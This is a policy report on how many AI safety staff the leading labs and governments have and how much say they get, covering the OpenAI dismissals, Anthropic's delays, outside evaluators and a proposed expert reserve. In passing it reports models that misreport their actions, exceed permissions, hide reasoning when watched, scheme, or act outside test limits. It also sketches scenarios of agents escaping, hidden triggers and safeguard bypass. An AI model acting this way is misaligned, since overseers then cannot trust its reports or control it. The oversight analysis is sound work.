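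The company might also conclude from experience that people who worry about AI turning against its makers cause trouble, and stop hiring them. Anyone can check this by counting how many such people the company hires in the year or two after a public quarrel, such as OpenAI's recent one.

### A board that could not make its decision hold

OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive, the highest power on the five-level scale, and in November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, directors reportedly believed he had misled them, for example by making one director think that another wanted a third removed. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had reportedly listed 20 occasions when he thought Altman had misled executives.

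About 95% of the staff then signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring Altman back, and he returned. In March 2024 he regained his board seat after an investigation found that his conduct did not require his removal. The Washington Post reported that employees had no way to give the investigators information confidentially.

OpenAI's board had the authority on paper to stop Altman, but its decision to do so was reversed. The reported dispute was about honesty rather than a particular AI system, so this wasn't a clean test of a safety objection, but it is good evidence of where power lies in an AI company. The company needs its researchers, and if nearly all of them threaten to leave, formal authority may count for little. A safety person who expects to block something therefore needs colleagues who will support the decision afterwards. Transformer identified four safety-minded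 OpenAI employees who appeared not to have signed the staff letter threatening to leave.

This also makes later appointments less reassuring. Mother Jones describes the safety researcher Paul Christiano as a current OpenAI board member, and he has said publicly, in a personal capacity, that there is a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people. He is about as alarmed and as well qualified as a director could be, but he and the rest of the board may not be able to enforce an unpopular decision.

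By May 2024, eight people known for their concern about safety had left OpenAI. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, said his team had been "struggling for compute" despite the promise of 20%, and that he had long disagreed with the leadership about priorities. OpenAI closed the team and said it would integrate its members more widely into research. A December 2023 OpenAI post about grants for superalignment research had credited ten people, apart from administrative and communications staff, and three of them were still at the company. One was Collin Burns, who was later director of CAISI for four days.

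Two of the eight did not leave by choice. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, though it was unclear what information. Aschenbrenner says the allegation was a pretext and that he was actually fired for taking security concerns to the board.

Leike's complaint supports the lower estimate in the argument about computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised computing power to a team led by its own chief scientist, but according to Leike, who co-led the team, it still ran short. A company that took the danger less seriously would be unlikely to set aside even 3% voluntarily.

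### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. Korbak was the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had been pressing companies to agree not to build AI whose written reasoning people can no longer follow, and had discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive. Wang had signed a letter in which employees of several AI companies asked the US government to help pace AI development.

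The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On September 1 a news site reported on the design of OpenAI's latest model, and the company began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app. The investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had been in contact with Balesni and Korbak. Greenblatt denies leaking anything. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

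The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company or received a written explanation. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said that OpenAI blamed the way he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about his proposal, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately.

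In a note printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in a public letter. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. She added that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email in itself.

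Both accounts could be partly true. A company searching for a leak has reason to be suspicious when staff have been exchanging disappearing messages with the person it suspects. It may also find it easier to fire employees who have spent months criticising it. OpenAI says there was a more serious breach but won't say what it was, so outsiders can't judge whether the punishment was fair. They can't learn much from its support for the letter's recommendations either, because, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company would have expressed that support whether or not it meant it. A better test is whether OpenAI clearly writes down how employees may work with outside safety groups, as the letter asked.

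The dismissals affect Shlegeris's argument differently depending on which account is right. If the researchers are right, the case fits the argument. Unlike a measure that burdens nobody, an agreement not to build certain kinds of AI could deprive the company of a more powerful model, so the three were no longer easier to keep than to fire. If OpenAI is right, the case reveals little about how the company treats criticism, but it exposes a weakness in the essay's plan. The plan relies on outsiders to multiply the efforts of the ten, which they can't do without regular contact. Greenblatt, whose conversations with Shlegeris helped to shape the essay, was one of the outsiders involved in the case.

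Under either account, OpenAI lost three experienced people on the same afternoon. If a planner had listed six posts at a company, all filled, and lost three of the holders this way, coverage would fall from 100% to 50%. Korbak also says that former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. He is not neutral, but their fear would be reasonable even if he had broken a rule, because nobody knows which rule it was.

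The dismissals drew political attention to the company. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a model paused until independent oversight exists. Such attention makes it a little harder for the company to fire another safety researcher.

Safety staff should get written permission to talk to an outsider, and it should name the channel as well as the person. They should also ask in writing for the company to revoke any access they don't need. These precautions won't protect someone the company is determined to remove, but they make it harder for the company to cite a technical breach of its rules as the reason.

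### When companies did hold back

Only days before the dismissals at OpenAI, the company scrapped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests and concerns from its researchers, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model misreported its actions more often than its predecessor did. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of the company's standards.

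The scrapped release is better evidence of influence than most, because OpenAI gave up a product that already had a release date. But the objection was fairly easy to accept. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to scrap it. Objecting successfully to a model that customers would love is harder, and this case is little evidence of whether such an objection would succeed.

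The clearest case of safety staff affecting a launch at Anthropic is from February 2025. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, says that members of the safety team warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then close to release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were launching models, and Amodei was completing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than feared, and Anthropic released it.

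The safety team had three advantages in that case: it could reach the chief executive directly, it raised the problem before the launch, and company policy already set out what Anthropic would have to do if the model proved dangerous. Amodei still called the delay painful, though it lasted only days. The episode doesn't show what he would have done if the results had been bad.

In November 2026 he announced a longer delay, this time to pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a model. Anthropic moved the start from November to January. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company wanted time to protect its models better against theft and to make them behave as intended more reliably. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

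It is unclear how much safety staff influenced the decision. Amodei presented it as the company holding itself to a higher standard, and no published account identifies anyone who argued for it. Several things had already made the decision more likely. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed the summer's letter about pacing, and Wang guessed they made up 8–10% of the staff at the leading companies. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a widely read warning. Amodei had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He has also worked on AI risk since 2016, so he needed less persuading than most chief executives would. Anthropic is therefore a poor test of what ten people can do at a careless company.

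The six-week delay probably did little to slow AI down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small largely because Anthropic's other research continues. The company will also try out a rule requiring it to wait 14 days before using a new leading model for research aimed at making the next one more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping to this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks, and AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

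The waiting rule is also more useful to safety staff than the single delay. It guarantees them time to study each new model before that model helps build its successor, and they don't have to win an argument for it each time. Lifland also sees some value in practising the rule.

The delay was meant to do more than slow AI down, so the estimate of two or three days understates its benefit. If work done in December makes January's model harder to steal, for example, the estimate leaves that out. But outsiders can't check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when it has done enough. The article also found the delay in Anthropic's share prospectus of October 26, which described it as "more than a month". It took this as a reason to believe that the delay was real, because false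 statements to investors carry legal risk, but also as a reason to doubt that it was a new act of leadership in late November.

Investors did not treat Anthropic's delay as a sacrifice. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the announcement. Amodei argues that a six-week delay is substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

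The most important part of the announcement for staffing may be that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work in recent months, and is moving more than 100 others. Most of those already moved came from the teams that train and run its models. The 2025 count put its technical safety staff at only 40. Definitions of safety work differ, and much of the new work is security, but a company can evidently enlarge its safety workforce faster than any fellowship can.

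AI companies can quickly move their engineers onto safety work, which challenges the premise that nobody can produce trained people on the spot, but they can move them back just as quickly. These engineers already know the systems, though they may know much less about how a test can mislead. The case for a larger safety field is therefore weaker for people who fix systems than for people who judge whether the fixes are good enough.

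### Staying or leaving

Safety staff who keep losing arguments have to decide whether to stay. Shlegeris usually advises people to stay if the company has very few safety staff, though his advice depends on the person's skills. The first few matter most because nobody else will do their work. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where gaining or losing one person makes less difference. A related worry is that departures lead to more departures, because when the most cautious people leave, the remaining employees are less cautious on average and the next cautious person has fewer allies.

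In Shlegeris's experience, most people who left the leading companies over their lack of caution left because they found the work unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere. Other participants replied that several people had left OpenAI with pointed public messages. They also argued that people who leave know more than outsiders about what they could have achieved by staying. If those people conclude that a post is useless, that is some evidence that it is, but not conclusive evidence, because disagreement over safety is a more flattering reason to give for leaving than a poor performance review.

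Safety staff can also have influence by leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo gave up shares in OpenAI to be free to criticise it, and he now runs the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts people inside the companies read. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* links Coxon's resignation to safety concerns becoming mainstream, shortly before Amodei's September essay. The order of events suggests that the resignation helped, but METR's report on the Hugging Face attack appeared only days earlier and may have contributed as much.

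A resignation works only once, however, and the person who resigns won't see the next test result. Resigning makes most sense when the employee has already objected to something specific and the company has refused to change it. One former OpenAI employee in the discussion, who left largely because he distrusted the leadership, said that if security had been his reason, he would first have checked what measures the company had and objected to particular gaps. This is a good rule because it gives the company a chance to fix them and gives the public something more useful than general alarm.

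Anyone who plans to move into government should stay in their current job until they have an offer with a start date, because government hiring is slow and a person between jobs fills neither position.

### Lending a company respectability

Some critics think that safety staff do harm simply by being there. They argue that a company can use them to reassure regulators and promising recruits, which makes its work look more responsible than it is. They also accuse insiders of keeping their real views to themselves to stay influential, and so giving the public a false sense of security.

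The first charge has some merit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many people have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for, so a good reputation does help a company compete. But he also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided the matter, and says that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. This is his own account, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to seem a good fit. If this kind of feedback works at all, safety researchers have bargaining power before they accept a job that they would find hard to regain afterwards, so the time to ask for access to test results, a fixed share of computing power and the right to speak to the board is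 before signing.

The charge that safety staff stay silent is truer of some people than others. While still at OpenAI, Balesni wrote publicly that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone, and Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad to be allowed to say so. Neither was doing much to make the company look respectable. Their dismissal may persuade other staff to be more discreet, which would make the charge more accurate.

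The harm also depends on whether the person in the post ever changes the company's decisions. If they don't, the company improves its reputation without behaving more safely.

### How to tell that a post has become empty

A post can lose its influence while its title, salary and holder stay the same. Four signs are worth recording:

| Sign | What to record | When to worry |
|---|---|---|
| Late access | Days between a model's first use inside the company and the day the holder can examine it | Results arrive after the company has committed to a launch date |
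| Overruled advice | Each written objection, the reply, and what the company then did | Nobody replies, or the only objections that succeed are cheap ones |
| Withdrawn resources | Computing power and staff promised and received each quarter | The team's share falls while the company grows |
| High turnover | Departures and months of vacancy, compared with other teams | Several people leave after the same decision |

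Late access to models is the easiest problem to miss, because safety staff may not know that a model exists. One of Shlegeris's commenters feared that leaders might come to rely on AI and a small inner group, and late access would be likely if that happened. Safety staff can ask engineers on other teams when they first used a model and compare the answer with the official date.

Safety staff can be overruled on one decision and still have influence. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), the researchers who tested an earlier Astra model found that it recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. They told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. But the company had also paused its biggest training run for a few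 weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and it later scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. Safety advice seems to have influenced OpenAI's decisions in 2026, but not reliably.

Written rules also need checking for exceptions. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Safety staff whose authority depends on those requirements could therefore lose it during a race between companies, when it would matter most.

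The Superalignment team lost resources and had high turnover within a year. Low turnover doesn't prove that a team is healthy, because people may stay for the pay after they have given up objecting. If a team that used to object several times a year has stopped, someone from outside its chain of command should ask each member separately why.

Post holders are best placed to keep this record, but a private file of company decisions could break the rules on sensitive information. It is safer to keep the details on the company's own systems and agree beforehand, with a colleague or a director, on what would count as a reason to escalate or resign. Planners outside the company need to know only each post's current level on the five-level scale. If 32 of 40 posts have trained holders but eight of those holders no longer hear about decisions in time, useful coverage falls from 80% to 60%.

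## Outside evaluators and experts on call

A planner who fills permanent posts has to guess which company or ministry will face the critical moment. The alternative is to keep trained people in other jobs and bring them in when needed. In the invented example of four equally likely companies, placing one trained person at each gave a 30% chance of changing a bad decision. If all four could reach the right company in time, and were as persuasive there as its own staff, the chance would be 76%. But outsiders are usually less persuasive. If each has half an employee's chance of changing the decision, the combined chance falls to 48%. If they also arrive in time in only half of cases, it falls to 24%, which is lower than the 30% from keeping one person at each company.

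In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report from the Institute for Law & AI and two other research groups, O'Brien, Williams and colleagues argue that the US government needs surge capacity, the ability to bring outside experts into government service within days or weeks. They think that paying hundreds of specialists private-sector salaries all year would cost too much, and that federal pay ceilings would probably rule it out anyway. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, ordinary federal salaries were capped at $195,200 in 2025, while the median software engineer at a leading AI company earned over $500,000. Specialists' knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly unless they keep working on the newest systems, so someone who moved into government five years ago may no longer be current.

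The drawbacks are lack of trust, lack of access and ignorance of the organisation. Even CAISI's testers had little influence on the decision to restrict Fable 5, and an outsider without a login or an inside contact would have had less. Nobody will call in outsiders about a warning sign that insiders have missed. Experts on call are therefore most useful before a release with a known date or in a crisis that lasts for weeks, though the response in the first hours still depends on whoever is already there.

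### Seven crises and eight kinds of expertise

O’Brien and colleagues describe seven crises that they consider plausible within two to five years:

- A public model pieces together secret details of American spy satellites from open sources.
- A Pentagon warning system raises false alarms and skips the step in which human analysts check them.
- An enemy state activates a hidden flaw in an AI system that helps run critical infrastructure.
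- An AI agent built for espionage escapes during a test and copies itself across the internet.
- Hackers steal a model that is good at biological design and give it away.
- Someone gets round a model's safeguards and uses it to make a new pathogen.
- A drug company's AI agent designs a poison and tries to have it put into a reservoir.

In the infrastructure scenario, American grid operators use an AI system to detect cyberattacks. A week after a hostile state invades a US ally, they notice odd fluctuations in power, but the system reports nothing wrong. It may be hiding an attack, but switching it off would force them to rely on older, separate defences at an especially dangerous time. The government brings in AI specialists, who search the logs, trace where the model came from and look for a hidden trigger. In case they can't remove it, they also design a way for people to override the system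 and help plan a replacement. This work takes days or weeks, and the operators would probably have to decide whether to leave the system on before any specialist arrived.

For each crisis, O’Brien and colleagues list which of eight kinds of expertise the government would need. Adding up their lists gives a rough order of priority:

| Kind of expertise | Typical work in a crisis | Crises that need it |
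|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Finding out what the system can do and how it failed | 7 |
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Explaining the behaviour and bringing it under control | 6 |
| Multi-agent interactions | Working out how several AI systems affect each other | 4 |
| Engineering and hardware | Watching computer use, rolling back or shutting down a system | 4 |
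| Adversarial defence | Protecting models from theft, removing hidden triggers | 4 |
| Data integrity and forensics | Tracing corrupted or secret data | 4 |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Checking security controls against standards | 1 |
| Application-layer security | Stopping users from getting round safeguards | 0 |

A reserve should probably recruit model testers first, since every crisis needs them. The rest of the ranking is less reliable. The zero is odd, because the pathogen case begins with someone bypassing a model's safeguards. The scenarios also can't show how often surge experts would be useful, because O'Brien and colleagues included only crises where they thought such experts could help substantially.

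### Why fast hiring takes months

O’Brien and colleagues found three legal routes that suit short-term service:

| Route | Who can use it | What it forbids | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres, after 90 days with their employer | Hiring from companies, hiring independent researchers, supervising federal staff | The lender, the government or both |
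| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone | Doing regular employees' work, covering staff shortages, supervising federal staff | The government, up to about $163,000 a year, or nobody if the expert waives pay |
| Schedule A | Usually anyone, though one version covers only university teachers | Varies; the version for critical needs allows at most 60 days in 12 months | The government |

The first route excludes employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who know the most advanced systems best. The second becomes harder to use as an agency gains expertise, because consultants aren't allowed to do work that its regular staff already do. An agency that already has model testers could therefore have trouble bringing in more. Schedule A has fewer such limits, and its version for critical needs could conceivably work within days or a couple of weeks, but 60 days may be too short if the experts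 need training first.

Hiring by these routes usually takes three to six months. The government has recently been slow at an easier task. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management launched Tech Force, which places early-career technologists in agencies for up to two years. It attracted over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* reports that by May the office had hired roughly 200 people, of whom 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November, half the goal for the first group. An emergency might speed up the process, but almost none of those 200 recruits could have helped in a crisis that May.

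Security clearances add to the delay. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Only US citizens can get a clearance, and non-citizens earned 59% of the AI doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022. Past drug use can also disqualify people, and agencies judge it differently. An interim clearance can save several months, but some agencies restrict its holders so heavily that they can do little.

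Owning shares is the hardest problem for people from AI companies. Federal criminal law bars government employees from taking a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, and few people will sell their shares for a few weeks of public service. Someone who expects to serve no more than 130 days a year can become a "special government employee", who may keep an outside salary and faces somewhat looser rules, but the ban still applies. An OpenAI engineer with OpenAI shares might need a waiver to help with a crisis caused by an OpenAI model, which is the crisis that engineer would understand best. Agencies could settle the terms of such waivers in advance and publish them, which would also partly answer the capture objection.

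The rules on shares mostly don't apply to contractors. Under an existing contract, an agency can order help within weeks, or a month or two at most, but setting up a new contract usually takes several months or more. Contractors may advise but not make the government's decisions, and agencies must keep enough expert staff to judge the advice. Contractors also need agency staff to brief them. Keeping those staff is getting harder. Military Times' *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers* (2026) reports that the Defense Department's civilian workforce shrank from 778,188 in December 2024 to 695,248 in January 2026, and that the department lost about 7,600 IT workers. According to GovExec (2025), AI experts hired under Joe Biden were among those who left the government in 2025.

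An expert with a contract and a clearance may still be unavailable when needed. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the lending organisation can end an assignment at any time, and it is most likely to want its people back during a crisis. If one company's model has caused harm, for example, rival companies will want their own specialists to check whether their models could do the same.

### Proposals for a reserve

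O'Brien and colleagues' main proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. The government would choose experts from companies, universities and nonprofits, clear them in advance and let them stay in their usual jobs until it called them up. They would get pay and job protection similar to military reservists' and train together, perhaps twice a year. A new Top Secret clearance costs an agency over $5,000, so clearing 200 people would cost a little over $1 million, which is cheap for removing a delay of up to a year.

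Choosing who should run it is harder. The White House has prestige, but a new president could easily drop the programme. The Department of Energy has plenty of scientists, but responding to emergencies is not its main job. The Department of Homeland Security does respond to emergencies, but several researchers at leading AI companies said they would be less willing to work for it. CAISI understands the technology best, but had just over 20 staff when O'Brien and colleagues wrote. Given what happened to CAISI in 2026, the reserve should probably be housed somewhere with close ties to the officials who would make the decision, even if it has less technical knowledge, because the reservists can supply that.

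The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, has proposed a "Tech Force Reserve". Its members would also serve up to 130 days a year without leaving their private jobs. The Pentagon would pilot the reserve, either with $100 million from Congress for pay and clearances or on a smaller scale under its existing powers. The two plans use almost the same legal mechanism, which suggests that a reserve could win support from people who disagree about AI risk. But the institute mainly wants reservists to help the government adopt AI. Someone recruited to install AI tools may not know how to examine a deceptive model, so planners should ask what skills the reserve selects for before counting its members as safety staff.

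No AI reserve appears to have become law by late 2026. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law in August, on an unrelated subject, though the list is selective. Cooper (2023), in *House Bill to Form Civilian Group of Cyber, Digital Experts*, described a bipartisan bill for a National Digital Reserve Corps that would lend its members to agencies. PolicyRisk's *FORCE Act* summarises a newer bill, which had not moved past introduction by May 2026, for a reserve of private experts in the Commerce, Defense and Homeland Security departments. That reserve could be used only in a declared national defence emergency, so it would not help with a warning sign that came before one.

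Congress could use the annual defence bill to create a reserve. The House passed its version in July, including a programme for reporting AI incidents in the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. But Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text in mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

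The administration has concentrated on longer appointments rather than on ways to borrow an expert for three weeks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon, OPM Launch War Force Initiative to Recruit Tech Talent* describes a branch of Tech Force that offers software engineers two-year posts at the Pentagon, extendable to four. *Trump floats creating an 'AI Force'* (Graham, 2026) reports that in September Donald Trump also raised the idea of an "AI Force" comparable to the Space Force.

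### Evaluators as a standing reserve

Independent evaluators already do some of what a reserve would do. Their staff study models from several companies, work together every day and don't have to return to an AI company afterwards. But these organizations are small. METR has about 35 staff and Apollo Research has 19. Redwood Research, which develops ways to control AI systems that might work against their users, is also small. Staffing three posts day and night, at five people per post, takes 15 people, more than 40% of METR's staff.

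Outside groups' funding affects how freely they can speak. METR has relied on donations and has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Redwood has depended heavily on grants from Coefficient Giving. Donor funding protects both groups from losing a customer over a harsh report, but it also means a few donors could shrink much of this outside capacity at once by cutting their support.

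Companies decide what evaluators see and often what they may publish. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. Anthropic likewise kept the most important evidence out of METR's 2026 report. Evaluators can still have influence under these terms. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it was too ready to scheme and deceive. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it. Apollo could give that advice only because Anthropic had let it test the model early.

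An evaluator that a company turns away has much weaker options. It can test the model after its public release, when millions of people may already be using it. It can tell officials and journalists about the refusal, at some risk to its future access. It can't examine a model that the company uses only internally. AISI had a minister to lobby for it when it lost access to new models, but METR has none. An evaluator should agree on terms with the company while relations are good. The terms should cover how soon after an incident its staff may enter and which records they may read, and should allow them to say publicly if the company refuses.

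Evaluators could also lend people to the government. METR and Redwood are probably eligible under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act because they are nonprofits. An agency can't certify an organisation until it has a particular person to borrow, but the certification is then permanent and other agencies can generally rely on it, so one short assignment now would save time on every later one. The risk is that different plans count on the same few people. METR and Redwood staff worked on the investigation after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and in a larger crisis the company, the government and the evaluators themselves could all want them at once.

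### How Nigeria redeployed its epidemiologists

Public health has relied on redeployment for decades. In field epidemiology programmes, doctors and other health workers train for about two years, mostly by investigating outbreaks under supervision while working for a health service. The United States started the first programme in 1951, and Nigeria set one up in 2008. Graduates spend most of their time on familiar diseases, and their governments can reassign them when a more dangerous one appears.

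Nigeria needed experts on call in 2014, when Patrick Sawyer, a traveller from Liberia, arrived in Lagos with Ebola on July 20. The city had around 21 million people, and he might already have infected 72 people at the airport and the hospital. Within three days, the health ministry and the Lagos state government had opened an emergency centre. They chose the deputy manager of Nigeria's polio emergency centre, set up in 2012, to run it, and moved about 40 doctors with epidemiological training from polio to Ebola.

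Health workers eventually followed 894 people who might have caught the disease and made about 18,500 visits to them, or nearly 21 each, roughly one for every day symptoms could still appear. Nigeria had 20 cases and eight deaths, and the World Health Organization declared the outbreak over on October 20. The same epidemic killed more than 11,000 people in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea.

The comparison overstates what the epidemiologists achieved, because Nigeria's outbreak began with one known patient, while the other three countries had many undetected cases before they could respond. Nigeria also came close to failure when one infected contact slipped away to Port Harcourt and started a second cluster there. Ameyo Adadevoh, a senior doctor at the Lagos hospital, suspected Ebola and refused to discharge Sawyer despite pressure from Liberian officials. She caught the disease and died.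 If she had discharged him, the epidemiologists might have had a far larger outbreak to trace. The people on call succeeded partly because someone already in place had recognised the danger and had the authority to act.

The redeployment was quick partly because the polio staff already worked within the public health system, so nobody had to negotiate with a private employer or wait for a new clearance. They also knew each other and had a working chain of command. And they had spent years finding patients' contacts and visiting them daily, which is much the same job whichever disease is spreading.

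Most AI experts work for companies that compete with each other, and no official can reassign them. Investigators have no general right to enter a company. They also lack an agreed, dependable method for testing models, since a model may behave well because it has recognised the test. Serious AI incidents are still too rare to give many people regular practice in responding to them.

A government could copy the part that costs least, which is having reservists do ordinary work together. Reservists could learn the chain of command from two training exercises a year, but if they spent four weeks a year testing models at CAISI, officials would also learn whose judgement to trust. The four weeks would use 20 of the 130 days a special government employee may serve, leaving 110 for a crisis.

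## Testing readiness before a crisis

A reserve or a full list of post holders can appear ready and still fail in a crisis. A planner can catch many of the likely failures beforehand with six measures: coverage by post, the time to refill a post, deputies named, clearances held, the hours between an alarm and a qualified person looking at it, and how often decision-makers acted on past advice. But an employer can improve all six figures without being better prepared, so it matters how the planner collects them.

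Coverage, the share of listed posts with a trained holder, should be measured by questioning the holders themselves on a date their employer didn't choose. The easiest way to inflate it is to use a loose definition of "trained". According to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, a course on advanced AI that Peter Wallich, a former risk adviser at AISI, developed with a colleague has reached over 400 civil servants. Such a course can help an official recognise a warning, but a department that counted everyone who attended as a trained safety person could reach full coverage in a week. It would be better to give each holder a recent test result and have a specialist judge whether they can explain how it might mislead.

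The time to refill a post runs from the previous holder's last day to the day the replacement can do the job. An employer can make this time look shorter by counting only from the advertisement to the accepted offer, or by leaving out posts that are still empty. AISI has piloted "Class Approvals", which allow quicker hiring, and it would need to measure the full time to know how much they help.

A list of deputies is easy to get, but it can be padded by naming the same person five times. Asking a deputy to run the post for a day without notice is a better check. The security office supplies clearance figures, which an employer can inflate by including people who have only applied. Wallich also told GovInsider that British clearance rules can stop experts without a long history of UK residence from sharing what they know in classified settings. The clearance count should therefore include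 the outside experts an office relies on, as well as its own staff.

An office can measure how long an alarm takes to reach a qualified person by sending a realistic report to its duty address on a Saturday night and noting when someone who understands it replies. The drill only works if staff don't know it is coming. Real incidents also provide response times. According to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*, AISI detected its agents' unauthorised actions on July 28, 2026, and said it contained them within about an hour. That is fast, but the hour is counted from detection, and the investigation found that some agents had been acting outside the test's limits for a sustained period. An office should also measure how long a problem sits in the logs before anyone notices.

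The record of past advice compares a year's written recommendations with what the company or ministry then did. It shows where a post stands on the five-level scale of influence. It is also the easiest measure to manipulate, because an adviser can score well by recommending only what the boss already wants. Recording what people had to give up to follow each piece of advice makes this harder.

Here is a scorecard for an invented testing agency with 12 listed posts:

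| Measure | The agency's own figure | After an outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 11 of 12 posts | 9 of 12; one holder is on long leave and another took only a one-day course |
| Time to refill | 3 months | 8 months, counting until the newcomer could log in |
| Deputies | 12 of 12 posts | The same four people stand in for all 12 |
| Clearances | 10 of 11 holders | 6 of 9 trained holders; the other three are still waiting |
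| Alarm to qualified person | 1 hour, in an announced weekday drill | 9 hours, on a Saturday night without notice |
| Advice acted on | 14 of 16 recommendations "accepted" | 5 of 16 carried out, only one at any real cost |

Only half of the agency's posts have a trained holder who could read a classified warning, though the agency describes itself as nearly ready. A nine-hour delay would be tolerable for a warning sign with no deadline but far too slow for a fast-moving attack. Averaging the six figures would hide both problems, because having plenty of deputies on paper would raise the average without speeding up the response on a Saturday night.

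### A preparedness score that met a pandemic

Public health has already tried scoring readiness on a much larger scale. The Global Health Security Index was published in October 2019, at about the time Covid-19 began spreading. It rated countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems, compliance with international norms and exposure to biological threats, and it ranked the United States first.

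If the index measured readiness, countries with higher scores should have had fewer deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) compared scores with deaths per million up to July 1, 2020, and found a correlation of 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, another measure of health security. Correlations range from -1 to 1, and a good index would have produced a clearly negative one. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, so checking one against the other would not have revealed the problem. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (2020) found that the index did similarly poorly for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reported that, by 2022, most published tests of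 the index against the epidemic had concluded that it failed.

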